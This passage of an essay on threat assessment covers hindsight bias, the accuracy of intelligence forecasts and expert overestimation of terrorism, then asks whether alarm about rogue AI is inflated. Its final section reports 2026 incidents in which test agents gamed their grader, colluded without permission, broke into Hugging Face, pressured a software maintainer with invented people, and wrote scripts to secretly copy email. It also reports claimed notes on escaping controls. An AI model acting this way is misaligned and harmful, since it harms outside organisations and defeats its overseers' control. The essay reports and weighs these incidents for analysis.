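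### One group can do most of the harm

The other objection is that counting groups gives each one the same weight. The LRA was one of sixteen groups in Uganda. Its war with the government drove an estimated 1.8 million people from their homes, and the rebels abducted roughly 25,000 children by one estimate and more than 66,000 by another. Being right about the eleven or twelve groups that governments could safely have ignored does not make up for a single mistake of that size.

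Suppose that 99 groups kill 20 people each and one kills 20,000. The last group accounts for 91 per cent of the deaths. The average is about 220 deaths per group, eleven times the typical toll, so an official who judged a new group by the typical case would badly underestimate the expected harm. Even if he knew how rare such disasters are, he would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

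But he could know that one group will be terrible and still not know which one. When the LRA formed in 1988, it was small and had few weapons. It tried to win villagers over with songs and friendly conversation, and Lewis found that it looked much like the other fifteen. The Correlates of War dates the start of the conflict to 1993, when the group had already had five years to grow.

A group can also kill many people without endangering a government. Jones and Libicki put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government at close to zero, and the 19 September 11 hijackers were far fewer than the 100 troops that made a Ugandan group viable. Al-Qaeda would probably not appear on a list of groups that threatened the American state.

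## Is underestimation a real pattern or partly an effect of hindsight?

When the Lord's Resistance Army formed in 1988, it looked much like Uganda's other rebel groups. Readers today know about the long war that followed, so they will find it hard to see the group as officials saw it then. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once we know it happened. If the bias is strong, governments may seem to have underestimated some dangers that nobody could reasonably have rated higher at the time.

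### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003). He gave students in Israel descriptions, each about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know. One event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. According to the description, the Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks.

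The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them were told something false. The table shows the average estimates of the English-speaking students.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome had happened |
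|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. Because it rose for false outcomes as well as true ones, the students can't simply have been noticing what the evidence pointed to.

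Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a version with Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' lesson in caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Some revision after the event is reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, and then hears that the Gurkhas have won a fifth. The judge can rightly raise his estimate of their chances above 50 per cent. But this does not explain the results of a second experiment, in which Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who did not know it.

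In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An investigator judging what a minister should have expected before an attack has a very similar task.

### How strong is the bias?

An average shift of 11 points is modest. Fischhoff calculated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If an analyst would have put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent beforehand, doubling the odds raises it to about 10 per cent, and the attack still looks far from obvious. But the effect was larger for less likely outcomes, and the students spent no more than half an hour on each questionnaire. A commission of inquiry spends months searching the files and knows what to look for, so its view could easily be much more distorted than the students'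 was.

Later reviews also found a real but fairly small effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two figures are close when converted to the same scale, and they mean that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who do not.

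Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Seda and colleagues reported one of the failures in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. Most of Fischhoff's groups had only about 20 students, so his exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect, which many other studies support.

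Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Asking them to explain how events could have turned out differently seems to help more. Historians have a better remedy when they can find estimates written before the event, since these do not depend on memory.

### Pearl Harbor and the August 2001 briefing

Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book about Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter, a historian, asked why the Japanese attack in December 1941 surprised the Americans even though they were reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them.

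Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an intercepted message asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report where each American warship lay in the harbour. The purpose of the message was less clear then than it is now, because Tokyo was also asking its consulates in other ports about ships, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, which Japan also carried out. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. Fischhoff quotes this passage and credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the fleet's commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were hard to pick out at the time.

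The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, leaders interpret it according to what they already believe, and a reform that prevents one kind of mistake tends to encourage another. If an agency always reports the worst case, for example, its readers soon stop paying attention. This is a good reason not to expect perfection from the agencies, but misses could still be more common than they need to be, or more common than false alarms.

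The best-known warning before September 11 is the CIA briefing President Bush received on 6 August 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It looks more damning alone than alongside the other threat reports of the time. The official commission on the attacks found it was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his daily briefings that year, and the first to focus on an attack inside the United States. Most of the threat reports that summer pointed to targets abroad.

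The briefing gave no date and did not describe a plan to fly airliners into buildings. It did mention signs of preparation for hijackings and recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. The surveillance was two men taking photographs. The FBI later interviewed them and concluded that they had been behaving like tourists, so one of the details that now looks most like a warning was unrelated to the attacks.

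This defends the president against the charge that the briefing told him what was about to happen. It is a weaker defence against the charge that he should have done more, because the summer's reports together described an unusually serious danger. Even without knowing the target, he could have asked what the FBI was doing about al-Qaeda at home.

### Attacks that never came

Hindsight bias also affects how people remember false alarms. In a fourth study, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

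We know that no second wave of attacks followed September 11, so the widespread fear of one looks more foolish now than it was. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually blamed an American scientist, but at the time nobody could rule out al-Qaeda.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much one attack could reasonably change an official's mind. Suppose that in early 2001 she sees a 5 per cent chance that al-Qaeda can carry out an enormous attack about once a year, and a 95 per cent chance that it can manage only one every 50 years. The chance of an attack within the year is 63 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. Once the attack happens, her estimate for the first case should rise from 5 to 63 per cent, then fall with each quiet year.

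| Years since the attack without another | Chance that al-Qaeda can attack about once a year | Chance of another such attack in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 66% |
| 1 | 39% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% |

By this reckoning, an official who expected another catastrophe in October 2001 was reasoning well, even though she turned out to be wrong. An official who still expected one in 2006 needed a further reason, such as a belief that big plots take many years to prepare or that al-Qaeda was rebuilding in Pakistan. If he believed either, the quiet years should have reassured him less than the table suggests.

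### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by scoring forecasts that analysts recorded in advance. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for a Canadian government unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, its 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

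Of the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could score, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. The analysts were too cautious, because events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Their average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, so overall they did not expect too many or too few events.

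This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the analysts judged dangers correctly. Many of their forecasts were about other things, such as elections, and some predicted that something would not happen. If analysts feared coups too much and neglected militias, the errors could cancel out in the average. A score also covers only the questions analysts thought to ask. The Arab uprisings began near the end of the period, and an analyst who had written nothing about a possible revolt would have lost no points.

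The political experts whose predictions Philip Tetlock collected over many years did much worse. They beat undergraduates but lost to simple statistical models, and they were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes measured how well each group's forecasts distinguished events that happened from events that did not. On a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 per cent, the Canadians scored 76 and Tetlock's best forecasters about 20.

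*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that scored another 2,013 forecasts, found the same accuracy and caution, and found no support for the idea that easier questions explain the Canadians' results. Mandel and Barnes think accountability is more important. Tetlock's experts knew that he would report their answers anonymously, whereas an intelligence analyst has to defend a forecast to sceptical managers.

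Jeffrey Friedman's survey of national security officials shows how overconfident they can be without such checks. When the officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

This kind of overconfidence leads to both misses and false alarms, but the officials' errors leaned towards false alarms. Their estimates were 22 percentage points too low for statements they rated 10 per cent likely, and 33 points too high for those they rated 90 per cent likely. This tendency was stronger when they predicted future events than when they judged present facts.

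The officials also leaned towards whichever statement Friedman showed them. An official with this habit will lean towards yes when asking whether an attack is coming, but also when asking whether a ceasefire will hold. The habit could therefore lead an agency to exaggerate a threat it is investigating and to miss one from a group it believes it has deterred.

Friedman also cites Tetlock's finding that foreign policy experts overrate the chance of a change to the status quo. Most attacks and insurgencies would be such changes, so experts probably tend to raise too many alarms about the possibilities they consider.

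### Expert predictions of nuclear attack and another September 11

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on weapons of mass destruction and national security. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied. The table compares their ten-year forecasts with what had happened by mid-2015.

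| Event | Median estimate | Average estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | None |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% | None that clearly qualifies |
| A dirty bomb that affects a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% | None |

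(A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.) The question about chemical weapons is hard to score. Iraqi insurgents put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Sarin gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but the United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian army rather than terrorists.

The four experts who were certain that there would be a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong, but the group as a whole may not have been. Lugar thought the answers implied a chance of up to 70 per cent that at least one of the four kinds of attack would happen in that time. Even if the chance was 70 per cent, there was a 30 per cent chance that none would happen. A sceptic who put the risk at 5 per cent would have given that outcome a 95 per cent chance. The absence of an attack therefore favours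 the sceptic's estimate by only about three to one.

The experts' forecasts about new nuclear states are better evidence of overestimation. The median respondent expected four more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and 69 of the 77 experts who answered predicted two or more. At most one country acquired them, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006.

Lugar chose the experts himself and warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. People who spend their careers preventing a danger may rate it higher than others would, either because they know more about it or because they think about it every day. No one who answered the question thought their own country was spending too much on preventing the spread of such weapons.

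In a 2006 survey by Foreign Policy magazine and the Center for American Progress, a Washington research institute, 57 per cent of American security experts thought an attack on the scale of the London bombings was likely or certain to hit the United States by the end of that year. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, 84 per cent expected an attack within five years on the scale of London or Madrid, where bombers killed 192 people in 2004. No attack of that scale hit the United States in either period.

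The experts, more than three-quarters of whom had served in government, also had to say how likely an attack on the scale of September 11 was by the end of 2011. *Collecting Expert Predictions about Terrorist Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) quotes John Mueller, who reported that 70 per cent of the 116 experts thought one likely, 9 per cent were certain of one and 21 per cent thought one unlikely. Mueller says the 21 per cent were correct.

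That is slightly unfair to the majority, since an expert who said the attack was likely may have meant only a 60 per cent chance. All 116 experts were also predicting the same event, so its failure to happen is only one piece of evidence.

Still, the forecasts changed slowly. In 2006 more than eight in ten of the experts expected an attack on the scale of September 11 within ten years. In 2008, after seven years without one, 71 per cent still did. By 2018 both forecasts had failed. The worst attack of those years, in Orlando, killed nearly as many people as the London bombings but far fewer than September 11.

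These surveys mostly point towards overestimation, but they covered dangers that experts already had in mind. The experts surveyed in 2006 were not asked whether al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq would capture Mosul eight years later. Such surveys are much better at showing when experts exaggerate a familiar threat than when they overlook a new one. This is consistent with Benjamin Friedman's view that agencies are slow both to notice threats and to let go of them.

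### What remains of the case for underestimation?

Studying only the groups that became dangerous makes even perfectly calibrated forecasts look too low. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 groups a 20 per cent chance of becoming dangerous, and 20 of them do. Her estimates match the outcome, but a critic who studies only those 20 will find that she underestimated each by 80 points. He will also find that she kept raising her estimates as the evidence came in, which makes her look consistently slow to recognise the danger. To show that she was biased, he would have to look at the other 80 groups too.

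Underestimation is much harder to dismiss as an effect of hindsight when someone wrote down the right warning at the time and superiors rejected it or failed to act. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suspected that bin Laden was sending followers to American flight schools and recommended that the bureau check such schools nationwide. Headquarters did not act on this before the September 11 attacks. According to press reports, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault from Gaza more than a year before the October 2023 attack. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed her scenario as imaginary.

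The Israeli case is the stronger of the two. The analyst had identified the plan itself, and the colonel's reply shows that he considered her warning and rejected it, so historians do not have to guess what he could have known. We would still like to know how many other warnings such officers received, and how many they were right to reject. Officials also sometimes ignore advice against alarm, as they did with the CIA's 1964 memorandum on the domino theory.

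Very large errors are also hard to blame on hindsight. In June 2021 American intelligence agencies reportedly thought that the Afghan government could fall as soon as six months after American troops left. By the second week of August officials were speaking of 30 to 90 days. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. Reporters published these estimates before the city fell, so nobody has to reconstruct what officials believed.

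American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before Mosul fell in 2014. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, admitted a few months later that they had underestimated Islamic State's will to fight and overestimated the Iraqi army's. In both cases, the agencies were wrong about an army that the United States had trained and paid for. There is better evidence for this narrower pattern than for a general failure to take armed groups seriously. The mistake may not even be specific to armed groups. In February 2022 American officials reportedly feared that Kyiv would fall to the Russian army within days, but they had underestimated the Ukrainians, who held the city.

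Some underestimation is real. Officials have rejected accurate warnings and badly misjudged which side would keep fighting. But the scored forecasts do not show that experts underestimate threats in general, and their forecasts about terrorism after 2001 overestimated the threat. The widespread belief that governments nearly always notice armed groups too late is probably due in good part to hindsight and to how seldom people study groups that never became significant.

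### What would a fair test need?

Researchers would have to list every armed group from the time it formed, including those that failed within weeks, as Janet Lewis tried to do in Uganda. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as becoming dangerous, such as holding a town for a month or killing 100 people in a year.

Researchers would then need the estimates that officials made of each group, with the date, the probability and the period covered. Vague wording is a serious obstacle. Mandel and Barnes set aside about 16 per cent of the Canadian unit's unconditional forecasts because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might" instead of numbers. They could not clearly score another 20 per cent of the numerical ones, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. When they counted the vague forecasts as 50 per cent guesses, the unit's overall score got only a little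 worse, so leaving them out did not explain its success. In a test of threat warnings, though, the vague ones may be the most important, and if researchers leave them out, an agency could avoid a bad score by never giving a number.

The hardest part is finding judges who do not know what happened. The researchers could give them a group's file as it stood on a certain date, with the names changed, and ask how likely the group was to become dangerous. Most experts would not recognise a small militia from another continent, though nearly all would recognise al-Qaeda. A second panel could read the same files with the outcomes attached, as in Fischhoff's experiments, and say how likely the danger should have seemed.

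Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gave a group a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerous, and the group did become dangerous. The judges who do not know the outcome say 15 per cent, and those who do say 40 per cent. Judges who know the outcome would think the agency's estimate was 30 points too low, but 25 of those points would come from hindsight and only 5 from evidence the agency undervalued. If the blind judges' estimates were also 5 points higher than the agency's for the groups that stayed harmless, the agency would be less alarmed than those judges about groups in general. The outcomes across all the groups would then show whose estimates were better calibrated.

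The researchers would also have to record what the government did about each group, so that they do not count a warning that led to arrests as a false alarm. This will often require judging what would have happened if the government had not acted, which is another reason to keep the outcome from whoever makes that judgement for as long as possible.

A few famous cases would not be enough to show a pattern of underestimation. If agencies put the average chance of a group becoming dangerous at 5 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, researchers would need roughly 185 groups to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error, and more if the groups influence each other. Jones and Libicki's list of 648 terrorist groups would be long enough, but it does not include what officials predicted about each group at the time. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic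 intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

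## Is alarm about rogue AI inflated in the same way?

Most expert forecasts about terrorism after 2001 were too alarming, although officials also dismissed a few correct warnings. People now argue both that alarm about rogue AI is inflated and that correct warnings about it are being dismissed. The alarming claim is that AI systems could escape the control of the people who run them, keep themselves running, and grow into a serious danger. Good evidence can exist for one part of this claim without any for the others.

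Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things a rogue AI might do: break into computers it has no permission to use, break out of the computers where its operators meant to confine it, escape altogether, or infiltrate an organisation as an insider. Sourbut writes that AI systems have already done the first two, while the last two remain hypothetical.

### What the agents did in 2026

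In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a task in many steps, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

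Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The trouble usually started when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents an impossible task. They looked for ways to fool the program that graded them, and the attack seems to have been mainly meant to find out how that program worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the program would also check how they got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check.

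The damage was limited. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, reports that most of the agents' attempts failed, though they gained administrative access to some of Hugging Face's internal systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. But OpenAI did not stop the attack, which died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

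Nine days later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

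The share of runs with such actions varied greatly between models. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts left behind by agents in earlier runs. AISI had also given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction in their reasoning.

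There were smaller cases too. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models reached real systems during tests. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But this is a count of reported incidents, and the Hugging Face attack became public in the middle of those 30 days, when many more people were looking for such incidents.

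Some of the more dramatic claims have weaker support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that part of the incident, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

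### From breaking in to surviving outside

None of these agents is known to have set itself up elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's hardware. They did not copy out their weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, so OpenAI could in principle have stopped them all by switching off its own machines.

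AISI had earlier tested models on simplified versions of the steps needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power. The success rate rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025, though the institute judged that models were unlikely to self-replicate under real conditions. That judgement covered older models than those that misbehaved in July 2026.

| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
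|---|---|
| Agents break rules to complete a task | Observed |
| Agents cooperate in large numbers without permission | Observed |
| Agents break into real organisations' computers | Observed |
| A model can carry out separate steps of copying itself | Shown in simplified tests |
| A model copies itself to outside hardware and keeps running | Inferred |
| It spreads faster than people can remove it | Inferred |
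| It becomes a danger to a state, or to everyone | Inferred |

People can reasonably disagree a little about each of the last three claims and end up disagreeing a lot about the whole. To use invented numbers, suppose one person gives each claim a 30 per cent chance of coming true if the previous one does, and another gives each 70 per cent. The first would put the chance of all three at about 3 per cent, and the second at about 34 per cent.

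### The sceptics' case

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most thorough argument against the alarm. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements showed whether it would.

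Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because organisations trust a system with important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed the shop, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining the inside of a model. They also expect ordinary protections, such as good computer security, to limit the damage from any system that misbehaves.

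The incidents of 2026 support part of this. The agents misbehaved in tests, where developers are supposed to find faults, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code. But the tests put other people at risk, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Gradual testing protects the public only if the tests are sealed and someone is watching them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that the tests are sealed.

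Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They are right that published estimates vary enormously, but their objection to such estimates also applies to the claim that the probability is close to zero.

Other critics object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, points out that the agents' apparent plotting is text that a language model produced in response to prompts. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior", after the genies in stories, who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted rather than rebel.

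Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines excuses OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful.

Much of this concerns who is to blame. Hugging Face's servers were equally compromised whether or not the agents had intentions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which criticizes predictions of doom, concedes that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

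Khlaaf's argument does affect forecasts, though, because if carelessness caused the attack, ordinary care should prevent the next one. AISI's incident partly supports her, since nobody at the institute was monitoring the exercise as it ran. The institute has since tightened the network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations. Still, this is not very reassuring, because the danger appears whenever a leading laboratory or a government testing body is careless.

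### Earlier alarms from the same people

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, has made the charge of inflation most directly. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, collects his remarks. In May 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic repeatedly took what might be a legitimate concern and announced the most sensational version of it. He accepted that an AI system might grow beyond human control, but saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm. That October he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, that is, of trying to frighten the government into rules that would favour it over smaller rivals.

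Sacks's first charge fits the definition of threat inflation, but it was stronger in May 2025 than it is now, because agents have since broken into real companies. He has also said his own biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. So he and Anthropic disagree less about whether AI could escape control than about which companies and policies would make that likely.

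Sceptics can also point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This false alarm was about misuse by people rather than rogue AI, and OpenAI revised its position within nine months, much sooner than American officials gave up the idea of sleeper cells.

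The GPT-2 episode suggests that some of the people now warning about AI raise the alarm readily. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, constantly insisted while working at OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone who warns about every new model will eventually be right about one, so one correct warning is weak evidence of good judgement.

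The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that the median expert, rather than exaggerating AI progress, seemed to be substantially underestimating it on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that benchmarks exaggerate practical usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but that is little evidence that it could practise law. This is a good reason not to assume that experts who underestimate benchmark progress also underestimate danger. It is less convincing for hacking, because AI agents have already used the tested skills against real companies.

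### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

| | Reasons to exaggerate | Reasons to play the danger down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Rules that burden rivals; products that look powerful | Lawsuits, delayed releases and nervous customers |
| Safety organisations | Donations and attention | Access to the companies they study |
| Governments | New powers; something to blame for other failures | Economic growth; fear of falling behind China |
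| Investors | Excitement about what a product can do | Fear that regulation will reduce profits |

The critics' favourite example is Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after years of warning about its own technology. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the rules Amodei proposes would depend on outside testers with close ties to the company. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, notes that Anthropic has lobbied for limits on chip exports and that an early backer's philanthropy helps fund AI journalism. Both are opinion pieces by opponents of the company. They show that Anthropic could gain from alarm, which is a reason to check its claims against other evidence.

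Alexander replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Some people have also risked money to sound the alarm. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried.

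This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence that they describe its size correctly, since a sincere person can inflate a threat. Amodei may have founded a company because he was afraid, and the company may since have rewarded employees who shared his fear, as Glenn Carle thought the CIA rewarded analysts who fitted in. The experts in Lugar's 2005 survey were sincere too, and most expected several more nuclear states than appeared.

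Actions that cost money are more persuasive than warnings alone. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company trying only to impress investors would have little reason to do this, though outsiders cannot tell how much the delay cost.

Safety organisations have mixed incentives as well. Wijk and colleagues disclose that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure would make a report milder. Safety groups also don't simply repeat what Anthropic wants. The leaders of several groups signed a statement in the week of Anthropic's stock market launch accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety, according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers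 Agree on One Thing*.

Benjamin Friedman's theory predicts different responses to rogue AI depending on who would pay for limits on AI and who would gain. Most Americans barely notice the cost of counter-terrorism, whereas strict limits on AI would cost a few rich companies a great deal. If everyone benefited from those limits, his theory would predict a weak response to the danger. But if Sacks is right, the limits would protect the largest companies and make millions of customers pay slightly more, which is the arrangement Friedman thinks produces exaggerated threats. So the quarrel over Anthropic's motives is largely about who would pay for the rules.

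### The outages of November 2026

One recent alarm closely resembles the report of 5,000 al-Qaeda supporters. Microsoft's email failed on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States the next day, and Chase bank's systems broke down on 16 November. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News he believed superintelligence was behind the failures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin got the theory from a technology contact he would not name. The contact thought that programs that write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems.

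Mullin offered no technical evidence and said in the same interview that he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that investigators traced the FAA's failure to a contractor installing a router in Arkansas, though they did not yet know exactly why this had overloaded the network. Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft denied that AI agents were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), and the government's cybersecurity agency had told Mullin the incidents were unrelated.

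As in 2002, an unnamed source offered a conjecture, and the press made it sound more definite. Fortune claimed in its headline that readers' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", although Lichtenberg wrote in the article that Mullin's description was closer to the ordinary explanations. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, shares the contact's suspicion and doubts that the companies have been candid. He thinks outside researchers might be able to check the claim using public logs. Until someone does, it goes well beyond the evidence. It could also excuse whoever was responsible for maintaining the systems, although nothing suggests that Mullin intended this.

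### How rogue AI differs from an armed group

| Feature | Armed group | AI system | Compared with an armed group, a reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Recruits and trains people | Could copy itself, fully trained | More alarm |
| Supplies | Food, money and rifles from many sources | Specialised chips and electricity | Less alarm |
| Visibility | Secret from the start | Developers can record everything, until it escapes | Less alarm before an escape, more after |
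| Speed | Months or years | Hours or days | More alarm |
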